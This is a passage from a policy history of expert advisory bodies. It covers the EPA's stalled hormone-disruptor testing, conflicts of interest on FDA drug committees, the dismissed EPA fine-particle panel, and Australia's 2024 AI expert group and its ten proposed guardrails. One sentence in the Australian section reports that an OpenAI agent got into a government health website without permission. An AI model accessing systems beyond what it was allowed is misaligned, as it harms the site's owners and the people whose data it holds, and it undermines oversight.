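Tier 2 then stalled, and Maffini and Vandenberg (2022) fairly titled their history of the programme *Failure to Launch*. In July 2021 the Inspector General reported that the EPA had still not tested all pesticides for hormonal effects, although the 1996 Act required it to. By then, 52 chemicals had completed Tier 1. The EPA's pesticide office had recommended Tier 2 wildlife tests for 17 chemicals in 2015, but the programme had not ordered them. Some staff said they had been told to behave as if the programme no longer had a budget.

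Farmworker and environmental groups sued in December 2022. In October 2023 the EPA published its *Near-Term Strategies for Implementation* (2023), which it said would rebuild the programme so that pesticide decisions took better account of hormonal effects in people. This was close to the job Congress had set in 1996, before the committee added wildlife and industrial chemicals. A year later the agency's *Proposed Partial Settlement and Consent Decree* (2024) set out a proposed agreement, enforceable by a court, to settle part of the lawsuit. In August 2026 the EPA's website still had pages tracking its demands for company data on a first group of pesticides, with two more groups to follow.

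### Who or what was to blame

One explanation for the delay is that the committee reached agreement by including what every member wanted. This is partly true. The extra hormones and species slowed the work more than the 87,000 chemicals did, because each hormone and species needed its own tests, whereas the EPA started with only 67 chemicals. In 1999 the EPA thought that the rat uterus test, which detects estrogen, needed little or no further laboratory work, while the fish and frog tests needed full validation. A programme that looked only for estrogen could have started years earlier, but it would have missed chemicals that block male hormones.

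The committee had offered a way round this by saying that the EPA could use each test as soon as it was validated, without waiting for the rest. But it also said that the EPA needed data from all the tests to make accurate decisions, and the agency followed that advice instead. *Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals Research Program*, an outside review of the agency's research from the mid-2000s, reported that two tests on mammals had already been through validation and urged the EPA to hurry up with the others. No company had to run any of the tests until 2009.

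Validation was thus the main bottleneck up to 2009, but much of the delay came from the decision to validate every test before using any of them. The validation requirement was sound. Congress had written it into the Act, and a chemical's maker could reasonably have challenged an order based on a test with unknown error rates. But the EPA did not carry out the trial run its reviewers had proposed in 1999, which would have used the first 50 to 100 chemicals to evaluate the tests. AI evaluators have even more reason to run such trials, because their tests go out of date much faster.

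Money and management seem the more likely reasons Tier 2 stopped after 2015, since validation does not explain it. The outside reviewers had asked for dependable research funding, and the committee had run out of time and resources to finish a database for ranking chemicals. The Inspector General criticised the programme's management in 2011 and 2021. If staff really were told to act as though their budget had gone, someone senior had stopped treating the programme as a legal duty.

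There is less evidence that industry obstructed the programme. A Shell employee told the committee that the process must include validation, and a Maryland chemical industry group doubted that the science was ready to support public policy. But the pesticide makers' trade association asked the committee to study all the hormonal effects in parallel and to start without delay. Industry members also agreed to a much broader standard than the law required. The programme was already so slow that companies had little need to resist it. They did benefit from the delay, since their products stayed on sale in the meantime, though pesticides still had to pass the EPA's other safety tests.

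The committee finished its work in July 1998, so it could not complain that the EPA was not using the tests that were ready. Its successors advised on the science of validation, and asking about the unused tests was outside their remit. A permanent committee, like the one that advises the EPA on air pollution, would still have existed to ask.

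## The US drug regulator's standing committees and their members' financial ties

The FDA has more than thirty standing committees, so it nearly always has experts to consult. Most meetings concern whether one company's trials show that a drug works and is safe enough to sell.

The committees usually meet and vote in public, and the FDA announces at least some details of their members' financial ties. Researchers can therefore check whether advisers who take money from drug companies vote differently from those who don't. Several studies have found a small difference, but none has shown that the money causes it.

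### From question to vote

FDA staff choose the topic of each committee meeting and write the questions. The two committees that review opioid painkillers each have 11 core voting members, including one consumer representative, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. An industry representative may sit with them but can't vote. Members serve for up to four years, and the FDA adds temporary members with relevant expertise for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* counted 1,315 participants at 88 meetings, half of whom were temporary.

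The sponsor presents its trials, and the FDA's staff present their own analysis, which may differ. Committee members question both sides, and the public, including patients, can speak at an open hearing. The members then vote, usually yes or no, on a question such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They explain their votes, but the agency makes the decision.

The wording of the question put to a committee matters. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, the FDA asked whether approval should wait for further trial results. The advisers said it should, but the FDA approved both drugs before the results were available. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, disliked the "gladiator vote" on single products and preferred to ask committees about general problems in drug development. Members disagreed. Citeline's *Current, Former US FDA Advisory Committee Members' Reform Idea*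 reported a survey in which 95% of respondents wanted a vote on benefits and risks. A yes-or-no vote doesn't show a member's doubts, but when it is recorded, outsiders can see whether the agency has gone against its advisers.

The FDA seldom goes against its advisory committees' votes. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) examined 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, and found that the FDA's actions matched 88% of the votes. It eventually approved 142 of the 147 new drugs that committees had supported, and 20 of the 60 that they had opposed. This could mean that the FDA listens to its advisers, that the advisers are good at predicting what it would have done anyway, or that it picks advisers who will agree.

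### Counting the ties

Before a meeting, each member fills in a form listing their own and their spouse's investments, along with the member's consulting fees, grants and patents. If the regulator's staff find a conflict of interest, they can exclude the member or seek a waiver that lets the member take part. The law allows a waiver if the committee's need for the member outweighs the conflict, or if the sum is unlikely to be large enough to affect the member's advice.

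In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), Lurie and colleagues reviewed the transcripts of all 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. They worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant had declared a financial conflict, and 28% of individual attendances involved one. Consulting and investments were the most common kinds, and about a fifth of the consulting arrangements were worth more than $10,000. The FDA excluded committee members in only about 1% of cases.

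Lurie and colleagues then took one yes-or-no question from each of the 76 meetings with a vote on a specific drug, and recounted the votes without the participants who had conflicts of interest. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8, and stayed the same at 4. No recount changed whether the result was favourable.

The count of 31 probably makes the ties look more important than they were. Many of these votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from such a vote narrows the margin. Comparing individuals at contested meetings is more informative. Participants with any conflict were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than colleagues without one. Those with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely to do so, even though approval would seem to hurt the competitor. For those with ties to the sponsor itself, the study had only 11 usable meetings,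 too few to draw a conclusion. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company may reflect a friendlier attitude to the whole industry.

The FDA's defenders praised the study as proof that the agency's rules were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*. Lurie and colleagues replied, in effect, that a court would never tolerate a 10% bias in a juror. Lurie later described the relationship as "small" in testimony for CSPI (2024), the consumer group he had joined.

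### One company or several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It distinguished members with financial ties only to the sponsor from those with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors.

The results are odds ratios, which compare a member's odds of voting for the sponsor with those of a member who has no ties. The last column of the table converts them to percentages, assuming that a member without ties votes for the sponsor 60% of the time.

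| Member's ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | – | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 69% |
| Served on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 88% |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the ties had no effect. By that measure, the lean among members tied only to the sponsor is probably real, and the lean among advisory board members almost certainly is. Members with ties to several companies showed no detectable lean, perhaps because a specialist who consults for five firms depends less on any one of them. But a p-value of 0.48 doesn't rule out a small effect, and the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could be partly due to chance.

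Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand later reviewed 18 studies in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* and found mixed evidence on whether members' financial ties were linked to their votes. The evidence on people who speak at the open hearings was much more consistent. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of testifying favourably, and sponsors had paid for some of them to travel there.

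### Did the money change the votes?

All these studies compare people who have ties with people who do not, and the two groups differ in other ways. A company that picks doctors who already think well of its drug as consultants pays people who would have voted for it anyway. Companies also want the leading specialists. *Experts and Financial Ties*, by Kyle and Camara, found that advisers with industry ties publish more and win more government research grants, so some of their extra yes votes may come from reading the data better. When the paper used a statistical model to separate skill from bias, removing the ties had only a small effect on how members voted.

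If the FDA excludes people with the largest conflicts from its committees, studies of the remaining members may understate the influence of financial ties. Members may also fail to report ties.

Whether committee members with financial ties appear more or less likely to vote for approval depends on how a tie is defined. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition. Under a broader definition, members with ties were significantly less likely to vote for approval.

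To establish whether consulting contracts change how committee members vote, somebody would have to assign the contracts at random and compare the votes. A rule against conflicts of interest does not need that kind of proof. Judges do not hear cases about companies whose shares they own, even if nobody has shown that the shares would affect their rulings.

### Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex

In one case, the recount did change the result. Vioxx was a Merck painkiller, one of the COX-2 inhibitors, which chemists had designed to be gentler on the stomach than older drugs. Merck withdrew it in September 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In February 2005 the FDA asked 32 advisers whether Vioxx and two similar Pfizer drugs, Bextra and Celebrex, belonged on the market.

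The committee narrowly supported Vioxx and Bextra and overwhelmingly supported Celebrex. The *New York Times* then found that ten of the voting members had ties to the drug industry, and recounted the votes without them.

| Drug | All 32 advisers | The ten with ties | The other 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13 | 9–1 | 8–12 |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

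The ten advisers with financial ties cast 28 of their 30 votes for the drugs, or 93%. The other advisers cast 37 of a possible 66 votes for them, or 56%. Two advisers abstained on Bextra. Without the votes of the ten, the committee would have advised against both Bextra and Vioxx.

The ten members may have had honest reasons for their votes. A doctor whose patients cannot tolerate older painkillers is likely to value the new ones, and is also the kind of doctor Merck or Pfizer would hire. The vote did not decide which drugs stayed on sale. In April the FDA went against the committee's advice and asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra. Vioxx never came back, and Celebrex stayed on sale with a stronger warning.

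The case also exposed a gap in the disclosure rules. Since 2002 the FDA had required detailed disclosure at meetings about specific products, but it classed this meeting as a general one. At general meetings between 2001 and 2004, officials gave no details for 60% of the conflicts declared, compared with 14% at product meetings.

### The cap on waivers

In 2007 Congress limited the number of waivers the FDA could grant. GAO describes two studies, and both found that waivers became less common and linked the drop since late 2008 to the new law. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but waivers did not become common again. In fiscal years 2015 to 2024 they covered between zero and almost 4% of participants a year.

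FDA guidance from 2008 explained, in ten steps, how the agency decided whether a member had a conflict and whether the committee needed that person anyway. The FDA withdrew the guidance in 2019, intending to update it to match the 2012 law. By March 2026 the agency had not published a replacement, though the law had required one for more than 13 years.

GAO also looked at 17 meetings on opioids and other painkillers between 2018 and 2025. Of the 496 invitations to members, 15 ended in the member being excluded, sometimes by their own choice. The FDA granted one waiver, to a member with shares worth $25,000 to $50,000 in two competing firms. It also let members take part seven times despite a relationship that might make them look biased. The FDA publishes waivers but not these permissions.

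Patient and consumer representatives' ties to drug companies are mostly indirect, through charities and campaign groups that the companies fund. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) found that 38% of 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022 included a representative active in such a group. At 11% of the meetings, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. Even full disclosure of the representative's role in the group would not show the public who funds it.

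### What strict rules cost

Cooper and Golec offer the most direct evidence that strict rules reduce expertise. They found that the average expertise on committees fell sharply after a law in effect excluded members with conflicts. Votes for approval went up, though the law's supporters would have expected them to go down. Individual meetings can also lack a relevant specialist. A meeting on the diabetes drug muraglitazar, which raised questions about the heart, had no cardiologist, partly because the committee's only one had a conflict. The FDA's cancer committee received 24 waivers between 2018 and 2024, the most of any of its drug committees, which may mean that cancer specialists without industry ties are hard to find.

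Lurie and colleagues pointed out that 7 of the 16 committees they studied had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, so an agency that tries hard can find people without ties. Cooper and Golec measured expertise and votes, neither of which is the same as good advice. More votes for approval could result from weaker scrutiny or from better drugs.

The FDA probably does lose expertise when it tightens the rules, but it can recover much of it without giving conflicted experts a vote. It already invites guest speakers, who can present and answer questions after declaring their interests. It could also compromise, as Pham-Kanter's results suggest, by excluding people who work only for the sponsor, especially those on its advisory boards, and being more lenient with those who work for many firms.

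### Pain trials, discussed in private

The rules on waivers apply only to the FDA's own committees, so they did not cover IMMPACT, a series of invitation-only meetings on how to test pain drugs. Two professors, Robert Dworkin of the University of Rochester and Dennis Turk of the University of Washington, ran the meetings from 2002. Drug companies paid to take part, FDA staff attended, and the group published recommendations on what pain trials should measure and how to design them. The *Washington Post* reported on the payments in 2013, using emails released through a public records request.

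Critics objected particularly to a trial design called enriched enrolment. Researchers first give the drug to everyone and drop patients who do not benefit or cannot tolerate it. They then randomly assign the rest to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. This makes a working drug easier to distinguish from placebo, so a trial can be smaller and cheaper. But the result applies only to people who did well on the drug at the start, and in opioid trials, patients switched to placebo may feel worse because of withdrawal.

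The design had supporters because it answers a reasonable question, whether a drug keeps working for the people it helps, so it is hard to say how much the meetings changed the FDA's thinking. But the companies had a stake in the outcome and were paying to attend. If the FDA had put the same question to one of its own committees, the public could have watched, and staff would have checked the members' finances.

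The FDA uses its committees to discuss trial design. In 82 of the 409 meetings that Daval and colleagues studied, members took no vote on a regulatory action and discussed matters such as what a study should require. Fourteen of these meetings took place in 2011 and one in 2021.

### Aduhelm

The FDA can also take independent advice and ignore it. Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted they would fail. Once all the data were in, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slightly slowed patients' decline, but the other still showed no benefit.

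In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that Aduhelm worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. In June 2021 the agency approved the drug by a different route, accelerated approval, which requires only an effect on a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA chose the reduction in amyloid as that measurement. Officials had said at the meeting that they were not using amyloid in this way, so the committee never voted on the basis for the approval.

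The FDA's guess about amyloid later gained some support when a similar drug, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a trial. But the FDA did not have that evidence when it approved Aduhelm in 2021, and three of its advisers resigned over the decision. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, covered Aduhelm only in clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024.

Daval and colleagues cite the Aduhelm case as a warning that overruling advisers without adequate justification can damage the agency's reputation. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, was among the three advisers who resigned. Their figures suggest that Aduhelm was approved unusually quickly for a drug with a negative vote. The median delay between vote and approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one. New evidence may have emerged during the longer delays, but the FDA rarely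 showed it to the advisers who had voted no.

### Fewer meetings

The FDA convened its standing drug committees less often over time, holding 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. An earlier study, which Daval and colleagues cite, found that committees had reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6% in 2021. Possible reasons for the decline are that meetings are slow and expensive to prepare, that the pandemic disrupted them, and that the FDA relied more on its own reviewers.

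The number of committee meetings kept falling under Marty Makary, who became commissioner in 2025. That April he restricted drug company employees from serving on committees, to avoid conflicts of interest. By September the FDA had held seven committee meetings since President Trump's return to office, compared with 22 in the same months of 2024, according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. George Tidmarsh, the head of the FDA's drug centre, called meetings on individual drugs "redundant".

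Makary called the committees bureaucratic, expensive and often conflicted, and preferred what he called expert panels. In July 2025 a group of 12 people he had picked recommended removing the prominent "boxed" warnings from hormone treatments for menopause. In November the government announced that it would remove them. Health researchers told Inside Health Policy that almost all the panel's members stood to gain financially (*FDA To Proceed With 'Expert Panels' Amid HRT Conflict Concerns*, 2025).

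Removing the warnings may have been right, but the expert panels did not have to publish briefing documents or give the public as much notice as standing committees, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS). FDA officials told GAO that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did not apply to the panels. RAPS also reported that Daval and Kesselheim have questioned whether that is lawful. The Act covers groups that an agency "uses" for advice as well as those it sets up.

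### The return of the committees

Makary resigned in May 2026, and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, brought the committees back. In late July one of them voted 9–3 against a cell therapy for a muscle-wasting disease and 10–3 for a melanoma treatment that the FDA had already rejected twice.

The week before, a different committee considered whether pharmacies could use seven peptides to mix medicines for individual patients. Wellness influencers promote these short chains of amino acids for healing wounds, losing weight and much else. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted wider access, but the FDA's scientists objected that there was little evidence the peptides were safe. For BPC-157, one of the most popular, the only evidence from humans was a decades-old abstract that was never followed by a full paper, according to AJMC (2026).

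The government had recently appointed eight new members to the committee. Most had financial ties to peptide businesses, including owners of clinics that sell peptides and pharmacies that make them, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News. FDA staff raised concerns internally, and days before the meeting the agency added several experts, including academics without such ties. The committee narrowly backed six of the seven peptides and rejected the other by seven votes to six, with one abstention.

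The academics mostly voted no, according to Fortune (2026). The votes were so close that a recount without the members who had peptide businesses might well have reversed some of them, as it did for Vioxx and Bextra. The committee was permanent and met in public under the Act, which did not keep it independent but did make its members' financial ties visible. The FDA's *Meeting Roster* (2026) listed members' employers, and a week before the vote BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA's credibility* (2026) counted seven members with peptide ties.

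The FDA does not have to follow the peptide advice. In September it began a nationwide search to fill all its committee vacancies. Diamantas, who announced the search, resigned effective 4 December, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported that Sara Brenner would take over. FDA regulations let the commissioner appoint committee members, and the health secretary can also appoint them directly.

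## The particulate matter panel that was dismissed and met anyway, 2018–26

In October 2018 the EPA dissolved a panel of specialists helping it review the national limit on fine particles in the air. A year later, twenty of its members met without the agency, worked through the same questions and recommended a range of lower limits. The EPA kept the existing limit in 2020, but in 2024 it adopted a figure in the middle of the panel's range. The panel probably played only a small part in that change.

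### A limit with no safe level

Fine particles, or PM2.5, are no more than 2.5 micrometres across, about a thirtieth the width of a human hair. Many come from burning fuel. They can travel deep into the lungs, and researchers have linked them to heart attacks, irregular heartbeat and worse asthma. Scientists have found no concentration below which the harm stops, so whoever sets a limit must decide how much harm to tolerate.

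The Clean Air Act requires the EPA's administrator to choose a level "requisite to protect the public health" with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court that hears challenges to national air rules, confirmed that the administrator must not consider cost or feasibility when choosing it. The annual limit applies to the average concentration over three years. States must draw up plans to clean the air in areas that exceed the limit.

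The Act also gives the administrator a standing committee, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC). Tatel (2020) summarised its legal position in *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Andrew Wheeler*, an appeal ruling on who may advise the EPA. The committee's seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. If the EPA proposes a limit that differs in any important respect from the committee's advice, it must explain why. Few panels in the earlier cases had that much leverage.

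Seven people cannot cover epidemiology, toxicology, atmospheric chemistry and exposure measurement for six different pollutants, so the EPA used to add a larger specialist panel for each review. The particulate matter panel began work in 2015. The Union of Concerned Scientists says it had 20 members, while the UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Gillings School faculty member joins other experts in independent review* (2019) gives the number as 26.

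### The ban on grant holders

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then the EPA administrator, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from the agency's 22 advisory committees. He wanted advisers to be "financially independent from the Agency". The EPA's announcement, *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017), reported that members of three committees, including CASAC, had received more than $77 million in EPA grants over three years while serving.

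The directive's principle was reasonable, since a scientist whose laboratory depends on an agency's grants may hesitate to contradict the agency. The Federal Advisory Committee Act also covers that kind of influence. But the EPA awarded these grants by competition, with outside reviewers, and members already had to step aside when a committee discussed their own research. The directive also exempted state, tribal and local agencies that received EPA grants, although they might depend on the money just as heavily.

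The directive did not mention money from industry, so an oil company's consultant could still advise on the particle limit, but a university researcher with an EPA grant could not. Federal ethics rules had treated industry ties and agency grants in much the same way. A drug company's chemist, for example, may advise on standards for AIDS vaccine trials while the company develops such a vaccine, because the standards affect every developer alike. A grant holder could advise on general questions for the same reason. Studies of the FDA's committees had found a small difference in how members with industry ties voted, but the EPA offered no evidence about how its grant holders behaved.

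The EPA published new membership lists within days. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, the new lists included more people from industry and state government and fewer university researchers.

Sitting members had to give up either their grants or their seats. Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who served on the particle panel, kept his grant, and the EPA ended his service in 2018.

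### Three defeats in court

Scientists and campaign groups brought three lawsuits against the ban. The EPA argued that its choice of advisers was at its own discretion and that courts could not review it. Two district judges agreed, according to *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020) by the Emmett Clinic, a Harvard law clinic that filed briefs supporting the challengers. But the agency lost all three cases in 2020, as *Three Strikes and the EPA’s Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* (Boley and Showalter, 2020) recounts.

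In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, the New York judge Cote (2020) found that the EPA had not cited a single grant holder who gave biased advice. The agency also had not worked out how many committee members held grants, or whether removing them would upset the balance of views that the law requires. Cote struck down the ban on grant holders in April. Six days later the D.C. Circuit held that the EPA had reversed its own policy without explaining why or even mentioning the old one, and had not obtained the required approval from the federal ethics office.

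The D.C. Circuit did not decide whether a grant could compromise an adviser, and Tatel wrote that the EPA could still exclude grant holders if it explained its reasons. In June the EPA (2020) announced that it would not appeal and would return to its earlier policy, but it did not change the membership of its committees. By then CASAC, most of whose members the EPA had chosen while the ban was in force, had given its advice on particles.

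### Twenty scientists without an agency

Andrew Wheeler, Pruitt's successor, dissolved the particle panel in October 2018. He left CASAC's seven members to review the science alone, according to the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Presents Testimony on Particulate Matter on the CASAC Public Teleconference* (2019). The Clean Air Act does not require a specialist panel, and a smaller group might finish sooner. However, CASAC acknowledged it lacked the expertise for the job, according to a Union of Concerned Scientists article republished by Common Dreams (2019).

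The dismissed specialists first wrote letters. That December, former CASAC PM Review Panel members (2018) sent CASAC eight findings and 44 recommendations. They warned that the EPA's many changes to the review process were together damaging its quality and credibility, and wanted the agency to withdraw the grant ban.

On 10 October 2019, a year after the dismissal, twenty scientists began a two-day meeting as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel. Christopher Frey of North Carolina State University chaired the meeting, and Adams was among the members. The group followed the official panel's procedures as far as it could, taking on the same task, meeting in public, examining the EPA's draft assessment and addressing its conclusions to Wheeler and CASAC.

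The Union of Concerned Scientists, which had fought the Atomic Energy Commission over reactor cooling in the 1970s, hosted the panel. It wanted stricter pollution limits and was then suing the EPA over the grant ban, so a sceptic had grounds to doubt the panel's neutrality. But the EPA itself had chosen the scientists for the original panel, before the dispute began, and anyone could watch recordings of the meeting.

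The panel's greater weakness was legal. The EPA had to justify any important departure from CASAC's advice, but it could treat the panel's letter like any other public comment.

### From 12 to 9

The annual limit stood at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. When the meeting ended, Frey told a reporter that the panel would probably recommend between 8 and 10 (Reilly, *Panel touts tougher soot standards, hopes courts will help*, 2019). The panel was also considering cutting the 24-hour limit from 35 to between 25 and 30. All its members agreed to its letter of 22 October, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Air Pollution Experts Say Current Standards Must Be Strengthened* (2019) announced.

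CASAC met later that week and did not reach a consensus. Some members thought it was still too uncertain whether particles at these levels caused deaths or serious illness. Others pointed to new studies that found harm in places where the average was already below 12. The administrator sided with the first group.

| Date | Who | Annual limit, micrograms per cubic metre |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Unofficial panel | 8 to 10 |
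| December 2019 | CASAC | Split between keeping 12 and lowering it |
| December 2020 | EPA decision | 12 |
| March 2022 | CASAC, with mostly new members | Majority 8 to 10, minority 10 to 11 |
| March 2024 | EPA decision | 9 |

The EPA reached different limits in 2020 and 2024 partly because it used the studies differently. Each large study reports the average concentration its participants breathed. In 2020 the EPA gave weight to the average of those averages, 13.5, which was above the existing limit, so it saw less need to lower the limit. In 2024 it set the limit just below 9.3, the lowest average in its key studies.

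Suppose three studies link particles to early deaths in populations that breathe averages of 9, 13 and 18. The 2020 method gives about 13, which leaves the first population unprotected. The 2024 method gives a figure just under 9, which protects all three. But that figure depends on a single study, so an error in that study would matter a great deal.

Industry groups argued in court that the EPA's own reasoning supported a limit of 10 rather than 9. The limit applies at the most polluted monitors in an area, and most residents breathe cleaner air than those monitors record. The agency had accepted that a limit as high as 10.7 to 11 would generally keep exposure below the levels for which the evidence of harm was strongest. The EPA answered that it also had to protect people who lived where the air was worst. The D.C. Circuit accepted this, while noting that 9 was not the only limit the evidence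 could support.

### How much did the unofficial panel change?

In 2022, CASAC's majority recommended the same range that the unofficial panel had favoured in 2019. Several other things had also changed by then, so the match alone does not show that the panel had won the argument.

President Biden took office in January 2021 and ordered a review of the 2020 decision. That year the EPA dismissed CASAC's members, appointed new ones and restored an official specialist panel. There was also more evidence, including the study that reported an average of 9.3. Two people served on CASAC in both reviews. One of them wanted to keep the standard at 12 in the first review but concluded in the second that 12 was too high, which suggests that the new studies mattered as well as the new appointments. The EPA justified its new decision by citing the new evidence, CASAC's unanimous view that 12 was inadequate,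 and a fresh reading of the older studies. The court never mentions the unofficial panel in its long account of that decision.

The panel did have some ways to exert influence. Health groups cited its letter in their comments to the EPA, according to the National Environmental Health Association (NEHA). Lianne Sheppard, a former panel member, chaired the new CASAC, and Frey joined the EPA's research office in 2021. Because some of the same people were judging much of the same evidence, the two identical ranges do not independently confirm each other.

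Members of the panel had hoped that federal judges would listen to them if the EPA did not, but that never happened. Several groups challenged the 2020 decision, but the court paused the case in early 2021 at the EPA's request, and it was still on hold in June 2026.

Even without the unofficial panel, the new administration would very likely have reopened the limit, and its advisers would have had the same new studies. But the panel put on record that twenty specialists thought the limit too high, at a time when the official review had no specialist panel. That made it harder to present the 2020 decision as the settled view of the field.

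Official advice proved more useful in court. Several states claimed that the EPA had set the 2024 limit out of concern for climate change and environmental justice, meaning the uneven burden of pollution on poor and minority communities. The judges found no support for this in the record. They noted that the EPA had followed CASAC's recommendation and that the states did not accuse CASAC of improper motives. The states could more easily have made that accusation against a panel whose host campaigned for stricter limits.

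### Advisers dismissed, limit upheld

In January 2025, days after President Trump returned to office, the EPA dismissed all the members of CASAC and of the Science Advisory Board, which had helped review the agency's hormone testing plans in 1999. The Biden administration had dismissed the members of both in 2021. Congress requires CASAC to exist, but federal regulations let the appointing official remove advisory committee members at will unless another law provides otherwise.

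The limit was harder to remove. The EPA first told the D.C. Circuit that it would write a replacement, which would have meant publishing a proposal, comparing it with CASAC's advice and answering public comments. In November 2025 it instead asked the judges to strike down its own rule. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, describes the request as part of a pattern of asking courts to cancel a previous administration's rules so that agencies can avoid rulemaking.

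The EPA mainly argued that the Clean Air Act requires a "thorough review" of the science before any change to a limit, and that the 2024 rule rested only on a supplement to a 2019 assessment. On 26 June 2026 the court unanimously disagreed. It held that the Act requires a thorough review only for the compulsory five-year cycle, and that an administrator may act sooner on the studies that matter most. Requiring a full review every time would stop the agency from responding promptly to new science.

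The next month a federal court in California ordered the EPA to identify, by 6 February 2027, the areas that breach the limit (Center for Biological Diversity, *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard*, 2026). Kentucky and other states have asked the Supreme Court to overturn the June ruling. In October the EPA told states how it would identify the areas, but maintained that the limit should not take effect (Jones, *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling*, 2026). Some counties with readings close to the limit of 9 micrograms per cubic metre may dispute their results, because a common type of monitor may read too high. The limit was still in force in mid-November.

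## Australia's temporary AI expert group, 2024

The EPA's dismissed particle specialists could keep pressing for a lower limit because the law already required the agency to set a limit and review it regularly. Australia's AI expert group, which advised the government for a few months in 2024 on rules for AI in high-risk settings, had no such law to rely on. By the end of 2025 the government had dropped both the rules and the permanent body that would have succeeded the group. In November 2026 it again promised a testing law, after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website without permission.

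### Twelve members, five months

In January 2024 the Australian government concluded from a public consultation that voluntary commitments by companies would not prevent harm from AI. iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI* reported that the government planned mandatory "guardrails", or safety duties for organisations that build or use AI, and an expert group to help develop them. The group first met on 2 February and was due to run until 30 June. Its job was to advise the industry department on testing, transparency and accountability for AI in high-risk settings.

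Industry minister Ed Husic announced the group's 12 members in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). They included Bronwyn Fox, chief scientist of the national science agency CSIRO; Aurélie Jacquet, who chaired the national committee on AI standards; Terri Janke, an authority on Indigenous cultural and intellectual property; and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales. Others came from law, ethics, robotics and the study of how people use computers. Eight of the 12 were professors, and the announcement listed nobody with a position at a company that sells AI models.

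The announcement listed the members' posts but not their financial interests, so it did not show whether any of them also consulted for a technology company. The FDA's disclosures sometimes included this kind of information.

The AIIA (2024), which represents Australia's technology sector, described itself in a September 2024 press release as "an active participant" in the group, although none of the 12 members represented it. The phrase could mean that its staff attended meetings, or only that the group consulted them.

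### Ten guardrails

The advice fed into the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), which came out that September. Organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have to:

1. publish who is accountable for following the rules, and how;
2. identify and reduce risks;
3. protect their systems and check the quality and origin of their data;
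4. test their models and systems, and monitor them in use;
5. make sure that people can oversee the system and step in;
6. tell people when AI affects a decision about them, or when they are dealing with AI or its output;
7. let people challenge the results;
8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that outsiders can check;
10. complete an assessment that certifies compliance.

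Whether a use was high-risk would depend on how severely and how widely it might affect people's rights, health, safety or legal position. Software that decides whether a job applicant is suitable would count, but software that fills in payroll forms from timesheets probably would not. The department also proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, because nobody can foresee everything people will use them for.

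It is hard to tell how much of this came from the group. The AIIA credited the group with delivering the proposal, but the department published it under its own name. The department listed the group's advice alongside earlier consultations and talks with industry, academics, community groups and other parts of government. It said it developed the guardrails by reviewing other countries' approaches and taking "feedback from experts and stakeholders to date". Much of the content closely follows the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill.

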